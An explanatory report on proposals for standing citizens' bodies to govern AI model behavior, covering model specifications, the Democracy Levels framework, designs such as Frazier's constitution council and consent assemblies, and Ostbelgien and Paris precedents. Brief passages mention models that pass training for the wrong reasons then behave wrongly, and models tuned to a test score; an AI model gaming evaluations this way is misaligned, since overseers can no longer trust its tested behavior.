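# Standing institutions for continuous public governance of AI model behavior

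## What is a standing public body for AI behavior?

A standing public body for AI behavior is a permanent institution through which members of the public help decide how an AI model behaves, meaning what it will say, do and refuse to do. It has members, staff and a budget, continues between decisions, and has the right to revisit questions. Hardly any exist for AI so far. The companies that develop the models make these decisions themselves, and when they have consulted the public, they have mostly done so once, on a question they chose. Proposals for something more lasting include citizens' assemblies chosen by lottery, user councils, bodies shared by several developers, publicly or cooperatively owned models, and votes by members or holders of digital tokens.

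What any of these bodies could govern depends on where a developer settles a model's behavior, and that happens in more than one place.

### Where developers settle a model's behavior

The most visible statement of how an AI model should behave is the model specification, a document written by its developer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published one called the Model Spec since 2024. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its version a constitution.

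The core of the Model Spec is a ranking of instructions called the "chain of command". Instructions come from OpenAI, from developers who build products on the model and from users, and when they conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that neither developers nor users can override a fairly small set of hard rules, while a larger set of defaults applies unless somebody asks for something else. For example, a hard rule prohibits helping a user make a bomb, but the policy against abuse is a default, so a user who asks the model to make fun of him generally gets his way.

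A document changes a model only if developers train the model towards it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual methods. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. In preference training, people rank a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rank highly. In Constitutional AI, the model criticizes its own answers against a list of written principles, and the results become new training data. Anthropic uses its constitution in much this way. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the text directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. OpenAI describes a looser connection between its Model Spec and its models. It calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and names humans, not the model, as the primary audience. Going by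 these descriptions, a sentence that a public body added to Anthropic's constitution would affect the model more directly than one it added to OpenAI's Model Spec.

Models still don't always behave as the text says. OpenAI gives several reasons: training lags behind revisions of the text, it can instill behavior that nobody intended, and it never covers every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in a new situation. OpenAI has released test scenarios to check its models against as many of the Spec's provisions as possible. Outsiders would need something similar to know whether a rule had taken effect.

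Two further layers affect behavior after training. A system prompt is a standing text that the developer puts before every conversation. OpenAI used one on January 22, 2026 to make the default personality of its GPT-5.2 Instant model more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*, which list no change to the Model Spec between December 2025 and August 2026. Filters are separate programs that inspect requests or answers and block some of them. Developers also monitor use and enforce usage policies. The Model Spec covers some of this; for example, OpenAI promises in it never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. But a public body with authority over the specification alone would leave much of the model's actual behavior outside its remit.

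### Who writes the rules now

OpenAI's staff write the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can comment or propose a change, and dozens of people have contributed text. A broad group from different departments approves the final version. Outsiders can send feedback, and OpenAI has run some exercises to collect it. In pilots for an earlier version, OpenAI had around 1,000 people review model behavior and the proposed rules, but it conceded that the pilots did not yet reflect a broad range of perspectives.

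The text changes often. OpenAI announced four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026:

- September 12, 2025: principles for agents (models that take actions in the world on a user's behalf), and improvements drawn from a public-input process called Collective Alignment.
- October 27, 2025: wider guidance on mental health, and a new section against fostering isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.
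- December 18, 2025: principles for users aged 13 to 17.
- August 18, 2026: clearer principles on relational interactions with teenagers, and on how to handle false premises in a question.

Only the notes for September mention an organized process of public input.

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) on January 21, 2026. It credits five named people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and thanks external reviewers. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, objects that a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts, but none from the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude. Landemore is a leading advocate of citizens' assemblies and is arguing for a position, but her account of who wrote the document fits its credits.

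### How a standing body differs from a consultation

AI developers have consulted the public before. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI gathered principles from roughly 1,000 Americans in 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants paid ten teams to prototype ways of consulting the public, and Meta's Community Forums brought together people from many countries to discuss topics including chatbots. Each project ended once it had delivered its results. Landemore urges Meta to build a "standing global institution" instead of running such one-off pilots.

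In a consultation, the company chooses the question, so participants invited to discuss a chatbot's tone cannot turn the discussion to advertising, however much it worries them. A standing body that controls its own agenda can take up subjects that its host (the company, legislature or international organization that set it up) would rather avoid. It can also follow up on its recommendations. If the host accepts a recommendation but carries out only half of it, members can call the host back and ask about the rest, whereas participants in a consultation have already disbanded and can complain only as private individuals.

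AI models and the rules for them also change quickly. If OpenAI had convened a panel in the summer of 2025 and dissolved it that autumn, the panel would have had no part in the December principles for teenagers or in their revision the following August. Over the same months, OpenAI replaced its models several times. A rule that members wrote with one model in mind may fit its successor badly, and they can revise it only if their body still exists.

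Permanence does not guarantee any of this. A permanent council would amount to a long series of consultations if its host set every agenda and had no obligation to respond to it.

### Sortition and deliberation

Many of the proposals rely on two ideas from the study of democracy, sortition and deliberation, which a citizens' assembly combines. Sortition means choosing members by lottery, usually with an adjustment so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. The adjustment is necessary because people who accept an invitation differ from those who ignore it. Deliberation means members hear evidence, question experts and argue with one another before they decide, whereas a poll records the opinions people already hold.

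*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical British assembly on how the United Kingdom should address the risks of persuasion by AI. A lottery picks 100 citizens who roughly match the country's population in geography, age, gender, education and home ownership. They meet for six full days and four evenings, 60 hours in all. Experts, interest groups and the government give evidence, and independent facilitators run the small-group and full-assembly discussions. The government commits in advance to respond publicly.

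Ovadya and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their sketch. With only 100 seats, the assembly leaves many subgroups of the population without a representative. The organizers, rather than the members, set the scope at the start. Because the assembly ends with its report, a separate oversight body has to track what the government does with the recommendations. That body has limited power to compel action.

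### The Democracy Levels

The same paper contains the most developed scale for describing how much power a host has handed over. Its lead author, Aviv Ovadya, works at the AI & Democracy Foundation, which maintains the framework. He and his co-authors took the idea from the levels of automation that engineers use for self-driving cars. Just as a driver gives up tasks to the vehicle one after another, a "unilateral authority", such as an AI company, gives up roles to a democratic process, meaning one in which participants have a kind of equality at an essential stage of the decision.

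The five roles are informing decisions, specifying them, making them binding, initiating the process, and metagovernance, which means deciding how and when such processes should run. Each level from 1 to 5 adds one role to those of the level below. Ovadya and colleagues illustrate every level with a set of rules on how far an AI system may go in persuading people.

| Level | Role the public process gains | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
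|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The host writes the rules alone. |
| 1 | Informing | The host starts a process when it likes, with a remit it chooses. The process yields recommendations, which the host interprets and turns into rules. |
| 2 | Specifying | The process yields the rules themselves. The host applies them as they stand unless it amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand. |
| 3 | Binding | The host has no veto. It applies the rules unless a pre-established process finds them infeasible. |
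| 4 | Initiating | The host commits itself in advance to a binding process that starts automatically, for instance when a model is to be deployed. |
| 5 | Metagovernance | Democratic bodies that check one another also control when and how the rules come up for revision. |

The steps between levels are not equally large. Suppose an assembly concludes that a chatbot should not push users towards a political position. At Level 1, the assembly can stop there, and the host decides what counts as pushing and whether a user may still ask for a campaign speech. At Level 2, the members have to settle those points themselves, because the host must be able to put their text straight into a specification. The move to Level 2, which is the first to transfer real power, therefore also gives the members a lot of drafting work.

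At Level 3, the argument moves to feasibility. If the host company's engineers report that no training method can reliably separate pushing from informing, somebody has to judge whether that is true, and the company keeps a good deal of influence if the judge depends on its engineers for information. At Level 4, the company no longer controls the timing, so a new model with a persuasive voice would reopen the rule even if the company found the moment inconvenient. At Level 5, the members could decide that deployment is too late a trigger and choose an earlier stage of development.

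A company can use different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues imagine a developer that makes decisions about releasing new models at Level 2 and about its model specification at Level 4. A host can also make a decision binding only for a set period, such as two years, or until a model passes a certain benchmark.

The levels record who holds power, and the framework uses three groups of dimensions to assess whether the process deserves it. Process quality covers whether participants represent the population, are well informed and really deliberate, and whether their decisions have substance, withstand manipulation and make sense to outsiders. Delegation covers how well the host integrates the process into its operations, how firmly it commits itself, and whether it has the technical and legal means to bind itself. Trust covers whether the public knows about the process,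 is willing to take part and accepts the outcome, and whether outside watchdogs hold the host to its promises. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving to higher levels while these conditions are poor, because the host may then bind itself to a badly made decision.

By this standard, the AI companies' experiments rank low. In Anthropic's exercise, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles. Staff removed duplicates and lightly reworded the rest, and Anthropic trained a research model on the result. It also used one clause in training a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues accept that the exercise informed development, the role that defines Level 1. On their scale for commitment, Meta's Community Forums could also be at Level 1, because Meta promised in advance to respond to the outcome, though Ovadya and colleagues see room for a more substantive response.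 These ratings are judgments in a position paper, not measurements. Two of its authors worked at Meta, but a low rating hardly suggests favoritism.

Ovadya and colleagues call their framework "intentionally agnostic" about which decisions belong to the public, and they offer only broad considerations for when a higher level is warranted. They think the case for handing over power is stronger when a decision affects third parties, when those people cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process. Persuasion is a plausible candidate, because a voter may have to live with the results of an election in which chatbots swayed other people.

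The Levels Decision Tool is a more detailed questionnaire. Public-interest concerns and a need for diverse perspectives count towards a higher level, while emergencies and clear existing law count towards a lower one. Some answers can count either way, and the tool has no formula for adding them up. The host would normally fill it in, so the party that holds power also makes the decision about sharing it.

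Other parts of the framework are unfinished. Ovadya and colleagues drafted step-by-step scales for the delegation dimensions but deferred those for process quality and trust to a later version. The levels seem stable, because the Civic Tech Field Guide (2025), a directory of civic technology projects, still listed the same six in an entry last edited in July 2026.

The ladder ties a standing body's continuity to binding power, but how long a body lasts and how much power it has are better treated as separate questions. Level 1 covers processes that the host starts at will, and automatic initiation appears only at Level 4, after the host has given up its veto. A permanent council that picks its own questions but can only make recommendations therefore fits no level. Such a council is not unusual, since a government or company may find it much easier to fund a permanent adviser than to surrender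 a veto. Ovadya and colleagues themselves point to Belgium, where regional governments went from occasional citizens' panels to permanent citizens' bodies.

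## What bodies have been proposed?

Proposals for public bodies to govern AI behavior differ most in what would make a developer follow the body's decisions. Some rely on a company's promise, others on government purchasing or data protection law. The vaguest would have a government set up an assembly but leave the rest unspecified.

### Assemblies convened by a company

Aviv Ovadya, the Democracy Levels' lead author, published his first design, for governing social media, in 2021. In the Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy*, he proposed that companies such as Facebook hand their most divisive policy questions to "platform assemblies" of users.

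Ovadya's worked example is deciding which political advertisements Facebook should allow in the United States. Facebook's chief executive chooses the question and pays a fixed sum to an independent organization that specializes in assemblies. He also commits in advance to how the company will respond. He could promise to carry out every recommendation that wins over 70 percent of the members' votes, to explain in detail why he has rejected any that wins over 50 percent, or both. All American users can then sign up, possibly along with non-users whom the policy affects, and a lottery selects about 100 people who are representative of the population. They spend one to three weekends learning about the subject and at least one more deliberating. They can ask for more experts and rewrite proposals, and they vote on each proposal at the end. Ovadya estimates that the process could take less than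 three months.

He argues that companies have a selfish reason to agree, since chief executives often don't want to answer for decisions that will anger somebody powerful whatever they choose. He also argues that assembly members have less money and reputation at stake than the experts on a company's advisory board. That holds for people who serve for a few weekends, but members of a permanent council would draw regular pay from the company and could lose their seats, so they would come to resemble the advisers.

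The 2021 assembly answers one question and disbands. In *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023), Ovadya extends the idea to AI and makes it more permanent. He suggests that a developer such as OpenAI or Google, or a consortium of developers, convene an assembly every quarter to update its "AI constitution". AI tools would help with translation and with summarizing evidence. He also considers assemblies that run continuously, and a pair of linked bodies like those in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, where a small council sets the agenda and a larger assembly deliberates on it.

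A quarterly assembly could roughly keep pace with OpenAI's revisions of its Model Spec. But if its members changed each quarter, every new group would have to learn the subject from scratch and would have no stake in what happened to the previous group's decisions. The Ostbelgien arrangement handles this better because its smaller council is permanent. Ovadya and colleagues later mentioned a "democratic oversight body" that could manage a repeated process feeding into a model specification, though only as an example of what a more complex system might contain.

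Detailed designs for a council of users inside an AI company are hard to find. After press reports about Meta's internal AI guidelines, Siu (2025), of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, asked what would happen if users helped write the rules. A working council would need to decide how long members serve and whether the company can remove a critic, questions that Ovadya's assembly avoids by disbanding. It would also need a policy on non-users, who would have no seat even when the company's AI affects them. For example, an employer might use a chatbot to screen a letter from a job applicant who has never used it.

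Other proposals would involve people worldwide. Landemore suggests that the heads of AI companies convene a global deliberation. In an earlier piece for *Fortune* (2023), she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argued for selecting participants at random. One Project's *How to Make AI* calls for assemblies with authority to set binding goals.

### Frazier's People's AI Constitution Council

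Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026). The council would select three model constitutions. The design does not depend on a company's goodwill, because a developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its model to one of the three.

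The council has 100 members, chosen by lottery to represent the country, who serve two-year terms. Before their terms start, they receive a three-month briefing, first on the fundamentals of AI and then on current thinking about model constitutions. Experts in government and industry compile the material. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for evaluating AI models, would probably have a central role in compiling and vetting it.

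Council members choose among finished constitutions and do not draft their own. Leading developers and a handful of nonprofit and university research groups can submit constitutions, as can members of the public who gather at least 100,000 electronic signatures. CAISI analyzes the submissions for missing components and undue risks but has no vote. The three winning constitutions remain in place for two years. If technological change makes one of them outdated before then, CAISI can reconvene the council and suggest sample amendments. The next council can keep, amend or replace the three constitutions.

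No law would oblige developers to comply. Frazier expects that few would give up such lucrative business, and that large firms and nonprofits would come to prefer models that meet the federal standard. He wants a new body because so many Americans distrust Congress that they would reflexively reject its choice of values. (A government that makes contracts depend on what a model says may also run into constitutional limits.)

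Selection is a sensible answer to the drafting problem, since 100 lay members can compare finished constitutions far more easily than they can write one. But they can only choose among the texts submitted, and some of those come from developers. If the council picked the existing documents of three large developers, those developers would already meet the condition and would not have to change anything. A developer with no winning entry could adopt whichever of the three had the weakest requirements for it.

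CAISI has no vote, but it still has influence. It helps brief the members, screens the candidates, decides when to reconvene the council and proposes the amendments. Members who learn about AI largely from this one government office may well come to share its view of the subject.

The two-year period also fits poorly with current practice. OpenAI revised its principles for teenage users after eight months. Frazier does not say whether a developer could make such changes to an approved constitution on its own or would have to wait for CAISI to reconvene the council.

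### One disputed rule, from submission to training

Suppose people disagree about what a model should do when an adult says he has been thinking about suicide but is in no immediate danger. Some want the model to give him a crisis line number and stop discussing the subject. A mental health charity wants the model to give the number and keep talking, because someone who has finally told his secret may feel rejected by a quick referral. Everyone agrees the model must never describe suicide methods.

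The charity cannot submit its rule on its own to Frazier's council, because the council chooses among whole constitutions. It has to write a complete constitution and collect 100,000 signatures, or persuade a developer or a university group to include the rule in theirs. CAISI then screens the text, and its analysts might decide that a model that keeps talking to a suicidal person poses an undue risk. Frazier sets no standard for that judgment and describes no way to appeal it.

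If the text survives, it goes to the members. They are briefed on AI, but Frazier does not mention clinicians or people who have been suicidal among those who prepare the briefing. Members have to accept or reject each constitution as a whole, and those who support the charity's rule may dislike the same constitution's provisions on politics or privacy. Frazier also gives no voting procedure. The three winning constitutions could contradict one another if, for example, one required the model to keep talking and another required it to stop. Each developer would then pick the rule it preferred, and the country would have no single public rule on suicide.

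Next, a developer adopts the charity's constitution and trains a model on it. Anthropic could use the text in training as it uses its own. Some evidence suggests that training on a public text works. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compared the model from Anthropic's public exercise with one trained on a developer's established principles. The model from the public exercise showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on language, mathematics and tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. These broad measures give little indication of whether a model would stick to one rule through a long and distressing conversation.

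Much depends on how precisely the constitution states the rule. In its current constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Both sides in the suicide dispute could cite that sentence in their favor. If the winning constitution is no more specific, the developer's staff will settle the dispute when they write the training examples. In *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, Frazier (2026) similarly argues that listing good values in developers' own constitutions settles little if the developer resolves the hard cases by procedures it does not disclose.

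Once models are trained, Frazier wants CAISI to evaluate how they perform under each constitution, but he sets no pass mark, penalty or route for complaints. If a model kept talking in 95 test conversations out of 100 and broke off abruptly in the other five, the design doesn't determine whether its developer would keep the contract. His later research agenda, published in August 2026 for a working group that includes Landemore, still lists as open questions who should verify that models adhere to their stated values and what sanction should follow if they don't.

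Even if a model passed, the man in the example might never use it. Frazier's proposal would let developers offer other models trained to different standards, so a company could sell a compliant version to federal agencies and keep its own rules for the consumer chatbot. Someone thinking about suicide at night is much more likely to open the consumer chatbot. The council would affect him only if Frazier is right that the federal standard spreads through the private market.

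### Testing the model's answers

*The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026) proposes that Congress create a standing Commission on Public AI Use inside CAISI. For each field in which the government uses AI, such as the courts or law enforcement, a committee of experts and members of the public would write scenarios for testing model behavior and keep them sealed until the test.

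A panel chosen by lottery would study the facts and competing arguments in each scenario, then reach a decision and give its reasons. The panel would mirror the population that the field concerns, which for immigration cases means the communities that appear before immigration courts. AI models would get the same materials, and the committee would compare their decisions and reasoning with the panel's. Frazier and Reddie call the resemblance "public reasoning fidelity". The model that came closest would get a significant preference in government purchasing for that field.

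Each testing cycle would have a new panel chosen by lottery, so nobody could pack it with political appointees. The commissioners would be less protected, so Frazier and Reddie borrow rules from the US Sentencing Commission: staggered six-year terms, no more than a bare majority of seats for one party, and removal only for cause.

Sealed scenarios would help with the gap in the suicide example because they show how a model behaves, whatever is written in its constitution. But they would not measure whether the model complies with that constitution. A model could follow an approved constitution faithfully and still score badly because the panel reasons differently from the people who wrote it.

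Frazier and Reddie acknowledge several weaknesses. The test rewards a model for sharing the public's mistakes, and developers may train for the score instead of better reasoning. In technical fields, the panel will tend to follow whichever expert explanation it finds most persuasive. On abortion, firearms or immigration, there is no single public judgment to match, so they would test whether a model represents the competing positions fairly. This is reasonable, but it means models would not be measured against public judgment on the questions where people argue most about what a model should say.

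### The Edinburgh assembly and Rose's plan

The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) calls on the UK government to create a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, with adequate long-term funding and the university as its institutional partner. It also calls for the people most affected by decisions about AI, including children, to have a continuing role in shaping them. The report does not specify the assembly's number of members, length of term, powers or trigger for action. Members would presumably be chosen by lottery, since the university's announcement of the report, *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, defines a citizens' assembly as a randomly sampled group.

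The recommendation came out of the Data and AI Exchange, a one-day event on March 26, 2026, with 99 participants from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. They sat at 13 tables, heard expert talks in three sessions and wrote policy proposals on cards, which facilitators then grouped. Several tables independently asked for a standing assembly. This is decent evidence that people who deal with AI professionally see a need for one, but weaker evidence about the general public, because the participants were stakeholders and not a random sample. The university also wrote the final recommendations itself, and it would gain a role if the government followed this one. Its announcement cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60 percent of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI, but that result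 doesn't show that they want a citizens' assembly.

"AI and society" is a broad remit. The same event covered supercomputers, school curricula and health data, so an assembly could work for years without addressing model behavior. If the assembly did recommend a rule on how chatbots discuss suicide, the government would still need a law, a purchasing condition or a developer's cooperation to apply the rule to a model.

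Kris Rose has worked on governance at Meta and now works at IBM. His *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) proposes that the public set values and priorities while experts handle the technical implementation. Rose does not design a body of his own. He points to local efforts such as the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI, and mentions Frazier's council as one institution that could let the public move from giving input to exercising oversight.

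Rose's division is attractive because it asks lay members only for their views about what matters, which they plainly have. The suicide rule shows how hard it is to separate values from implementation. Both sides want the model to treat a suicidal adult with care, so a vote on values would be nearly unanimous. They disagree about whether the model should keep talking, but that looks like a question of implementation, so under Rose's plan the experts might decide it.

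To show that public participation works, Rose reports that trust in Taiwan rose from 9 percent in 2014 to 70 percent in 2020. Tang linked the rise to reforms that combined new digital tools with changes in values and communication. But Tang helped lead those reforms, and the two figures don't show how much of the rise came from them rather than from other events in Taiwan during those six years.

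### Consent assemblies for training data

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "consent assembly", a representative group that would decide on behalf of everyone at an earlier stage, when companies collect the data that models learn from. Websites now ask each user for consent, and most people click without reading. Individual consent also fails when a photograph shows someone who never had an account, or when its owner uploaded it years before anyone thought of training an image generator on it.

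A regulator or company starts the assembly process with a written request that describes the data, the purpose and the likely effects. A data protection authority could run the assembly. The organizer selects members at random, balancing them by attitude to privacy and the usual demographic traits. Groups with particular concerns may meet separately. Kyi and colleagues don't specify a size, but similar assemblies usually have between 30 and 200 members. The members can accept the request, accept it with conditions or reject it, and their recommendation goes forward if at least 75 percent agree. Regulators and companies that don't follow it have to explain why. When the technology or the law changes, a new assembly with new members reconsiders the question.

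In one of Kyi and colleagues' scenarios, a start-up offers to pay several online platforms for images that users have uploaded, to train a generative model. The platforms doubt that their users' old consent covers this and ask for an assembly. The authority recruits people who have uploaded pictures and people who have not, and holds a separate assembly for women and racialized people. The companies present their plans, independent lawyers and technologists give assessments, and the members refuse. Kyi and colleagues invented this scenario using a method they call speculative design. A specialist in citizens' assemblies reviewed the scenarios for realism, but nobody has yet tested the idea with real members.

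A refusal would limit what a model can learn, because a model cannot learn from images that its developer never receives. The route to enforcement is also clearer than for Frazier's council, since Kyi and colleagues suggest recording decisions as codes of conduct under the European Union's data protection regulation, which would require an enforcement mechanism. But control over data gives the public only indirect influence on a model's behavior. The assembly could keep private conversations about suicide out of the training data and still have no say in how the model answers a user who raises the subject.

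The procedure also has two gaps. A company whose request fails can submit revised versions without limit. Since every assembly has new members, the company would know which arguments had failed before, but the members would not. It is also unclear what happens if 60 percent reject a request and 40 percent accept it, since neither side reaches the threshold. Such splits may be rare. Kyi and colleagues cite a study of citizens' assemblies in which 90 percent of proposed policies won over 70 percent agreement. But a company's request for data may divide members more than a proposal they have shaped themselves.

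### The designs compared

In the table, "open" means that the proposal does not settle the point.

| Design | Members and selection | Term | Powers | Trigger | Route to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform assembly (Ovadya, 2021) | About 100 users by lottery, possibly with non-users | One question, under three months | Binding or a right to reasons, depending on the company's promise | Company chooses a question | Company changes its policy |
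| AI assembly (Ovadya, 2023) | Lottery; size open | Quarterly, continuous, or two linked bodies | Updates an AI constitution; binding force open | Calendar or an agenda-setting council | Developer aligns the model with the new text |
| People's AI Constitution Council (Frazier) | 100 people by lottery | Two years, after a three-month briefing | Selects three constitutions | New term, or a CAISI review | Condition for federal contracts |
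| Commission on Public AI Use (Frazier and Reddie) | Appointed commissioners; panels by lottery | Six years; one cycle for panels | Scores models against the panels' judgments | Testing cycle in each field | Preference in government purchasing |
| Edinburgh assembly | Lottery implied; size open | Standing; members' terms open | Open | Open | Open |
| Representative AI governance (Rose) | Open | Open | Public sets values, experts implement them | Open | Laws or company policy |
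| Consent assembly (Kyi and colleagues) | Lottery, balanced by privacy attitudes too; size open | One request; new members next time | Accepts, sets conditions or rejects | Request from a regulator or company | Decides which data developers may use |

Only Ovadya's platform assembly has come close to being adopted. He worked with Twitter on a pilot, which stalled when the company changed hands in 2022. Meta ran its own pilots. The largest involved over 6,000 people in 32 countries and covered Meta's responsibilities in the virtual worlds it was building. Ovadya reports in *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It’s Turning to AI* that 82 percent of the participants would recommend the format for the company's future decisions, though people who have spent hours in a discussion may be inclined to think well of it. Meta used the format to consult people but did not make it permanent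 or give up its power to decide.

Frazier's council, the commission and the consent assemblies have been proposed but not set up. The University of Edinburgh's announcement mentions no commitment from the UK government. In September 2026, Stanger still described a small number of private firms as writing the rules without input from citizens (*The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*).

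## What have permanent citizens' councils in government achieved?

Most of the evidence on how a permanent public body for AI might work comes from governments. The Belgian region of Ostbelgien has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, and Paris has had a permanent citizens' assembly since 2021. Both can cite official decisions that began with members of the public. It is harder to show that those decisions depended on the bodies being permanent.

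### How the Ostbelgien model works

Ostbelgien is small, but its parliament makes laws on subjects including health and education. On February 25, 2019, the parliament voted to create the Citizens' Council. In *The Ostbelgien Model*, Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025) describe the result as the first citizen deliberation process permanently linked to a law-making parliament. Their team at UCLouvain, a Belgian university, has observed the project from the start.

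The model divides the work between two bodies. The Council, with 24 members, chooses a subject and later checks what politicians have done about it. A separate citizens' assembly, recruited for that one subject, writes the recommendations and disbands. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* gives the sequence:

1. The Council calls for topics, and any citizen can propose one. The Council picks a topic, then decides how large the assembly will be and when it must report.
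2. The permanent secretary, an employee of the parliament who also manages the budget, recruits the assembly by lottery from citizens over 16 who hold no public office. Nobody has to accept.
3. The secretary supplies information, invites experts and chooses an outside moderator.
4. The assembly agrees on its recommendations and discusses them with the relevant parliamentary committee at an open meeting.
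5. Parliament must debate the recommendations twice within a year of the assembly's report. The Council and the secretary monitor what follows.

Parliament and the ministers can still reject everything the Council recommends. The Council is therefore a permanent body that sets the agenda but can only advise, a combination the Democracy Levels don't include.

The secretary chooses Council members by lottery from people who have already served in an assembly, so newcomers know how one works. Because only a third of the seats change hands after each new assembly, most members have been on the Council longer than the newcomers. Velghe and colleagues report that this rotation took some time to work well, partly because the COVID-19 pandemic made it harder for members to attend.

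### What Ostbelgien's assemblies changed

The Council had convened six assemblies by January 2025, on subjects including care, inclusive education and housing. The results Carnegie UK lists include easier access to low-income housing, seats for residents' relatives on the boards of assisted-living facilities, and money to attract young people into nursing and similar professions. In 2022, one assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools. A later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in the region in 2025.

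Neither Carnegie UK nor Velghe and colleagues give the share of recommendations the region has carried out, and a list of successes means little without the number of failures. Parliament might have done some of these things anyway. For example, a region short of nurses has an obvious reason to spend money on recruiting them.

Even a full count of the recommendations carried out could mislead. According to Velghe and colleagues, early assemblies often recommended things that already existed to some degree, or wrote recommendations too vague to turn into law. Those that already existed would count as carried out from the start. Organizers responded by encouraging members to explain the reasons for each recommendation, so that lawmakers could act on the intention even when they couldn't use the wording. This probably saves some good ideas, but it also gives lawmakers more freedom to decide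 what the members meant.

Follow-up has become stronger than the decree requires. Parliament only has to inform the Council in writing about how implementation is going, but Council members also regularly arrange informal meetings with the ministers and the committee president concerned, and their representatives sit in on committee meetings. If a politician has misunderstood a recommendation, these representatives can point that out before the committee acts on it.

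Parliament has also changed the rules, and not always in the Council's favor. It dropped a requirement that topics from the public have 100 signatures, because few got that many. But at least one topic must now come from the parliament's bureau, where the political groups set the agenda. Velghe and colleagues welcome this if it brings citizens in before politicians decide, but warn that parliament's control over the agenda should be monitored.

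The original plan was for one to three assemblies a year. Parliament reduced this to five per legislative term, or about one a year, because staff and Council members could not follow up on several sets of recommendations at once. A body with a broad subject such as AI behavior might well face the same limit, since each new set of recommendations adds more promises that somebody has to check.

Velghe and colleagues think choosing topics and following up on them do most to make citizens feel the process is theirs. They know the project better than almost anyone, but they are sympathetic to it, and one of them, Min Reuchamps, has regularly helped design such processes in Belgium. They also say the decree makes the assemblies compulsory, which protects the model when governments change. They are less confident about other Belgian experiments, including those in Brussels, which has a permanent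 climate assembly.

### The Paris Citizens' Assembly

In Paris, a single body of 100 members, the Paris Citizens' Assembly, does all the work. When the members' term ends, the city replaces them all by lottery. The assembly can put questions to the city council and submit formal recommendations called *vœux*. It can also draft a municipal resolution, which a member of the city executive introduces, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Paris*, an overview written with the help of AI.

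The first group served from November 2021 to March 2023 and chose to work on reading, energy-saving home renovation, and a code for street users. The council adopted its recommendations on all three. But the minutes of the final plenary session, Assemblée citoyenne de Paris' *Compte-rendu Séance plénière du 11 mars 2023* (2023), list only 31 of the members. Sixteen months is a long commitment for volunteers, and later groups served for about a year. From the second group onwards, the city also reserved 15 seats for residents from outside the European Union, who are not on the electoral rolls.

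Because the whole group leaves at once, Paris needs another way to follow up on recommendations. The city promised the first members a "droit de suite", a right to learn what happens to their recommendations, and held meetings to tell them in April 2024 and July 2025. It also publishes a progress report, *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (2025), which marks each recommendation as done, in progress or not done, with a short explanation.

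Some of the explanations describe real changes. The city set aside 50,000 euros in 2025 to replace missing or worn-out children's books, and since 2024 it has included foreign-language or bilingual titles in the yearly selection for schools. Others describe much weaker responses. The members wanted more book exchanges and book boxes, and the city replied that its next reading plan would encourage them. They asked for a label for building managers competent in energy renovation, and the city promised to study how to promote an existing certificate. Work on speech therapy in schools had stopped until the city could recruit a therapist.

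The report at least lets former members and journalists see which promises have not yet been kept. But city staff write it, so the city is assessing its own work. In Ostbelgien, Council members can question politicians directly.

### How 43 recommendations became 20 measures

The second group is the best known, because it wrote a bill on homelessness that the city council adopted in July 2024. DemocracyNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law* is an interview with Elian Belon, the city official who served as the assembly's secretary general. The mayor and her executive offered the assembly a choice of policing, homelessness or advertising in public spaces as the subject of a bill. The assembly chose homelessness, and 40 members joined the working group. Another group picked its own subject, making the city greener, but wrote recommendations rather than a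 bill.

The 40 members first defined the problem, then spent three to four months learning about it and discussing their early findings with officials and politicians. They then called witnesses of their own choice. In all, they heard over 30 witnesses and made seven site visits before agreeing on 43 recommendations.

The members then held three drafting sessions with politicians and civil servants. Together they went through the list measure by measure, asking what was possible and how soon. They merged some recommendations, discarded others and adjusted the rest to fit the city's existing services. The sessions, which were occasionally tense, produced a text with 20 measures. The full assembly approved it unanimously, and two members presented it to the city council.

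Chwalisz (2025), who founded DemocracyNext and helped design the Paris assembly, considers the joint drafting a major advance. She writes that citizens' assemblies usually disband after submitting their report, and that officials then take months to respond, during which the recommendations may be diluted or forgotten. In Paris, members were still involved when officials raised objections, so they could defend a proposal or find another way to achieve its aim.

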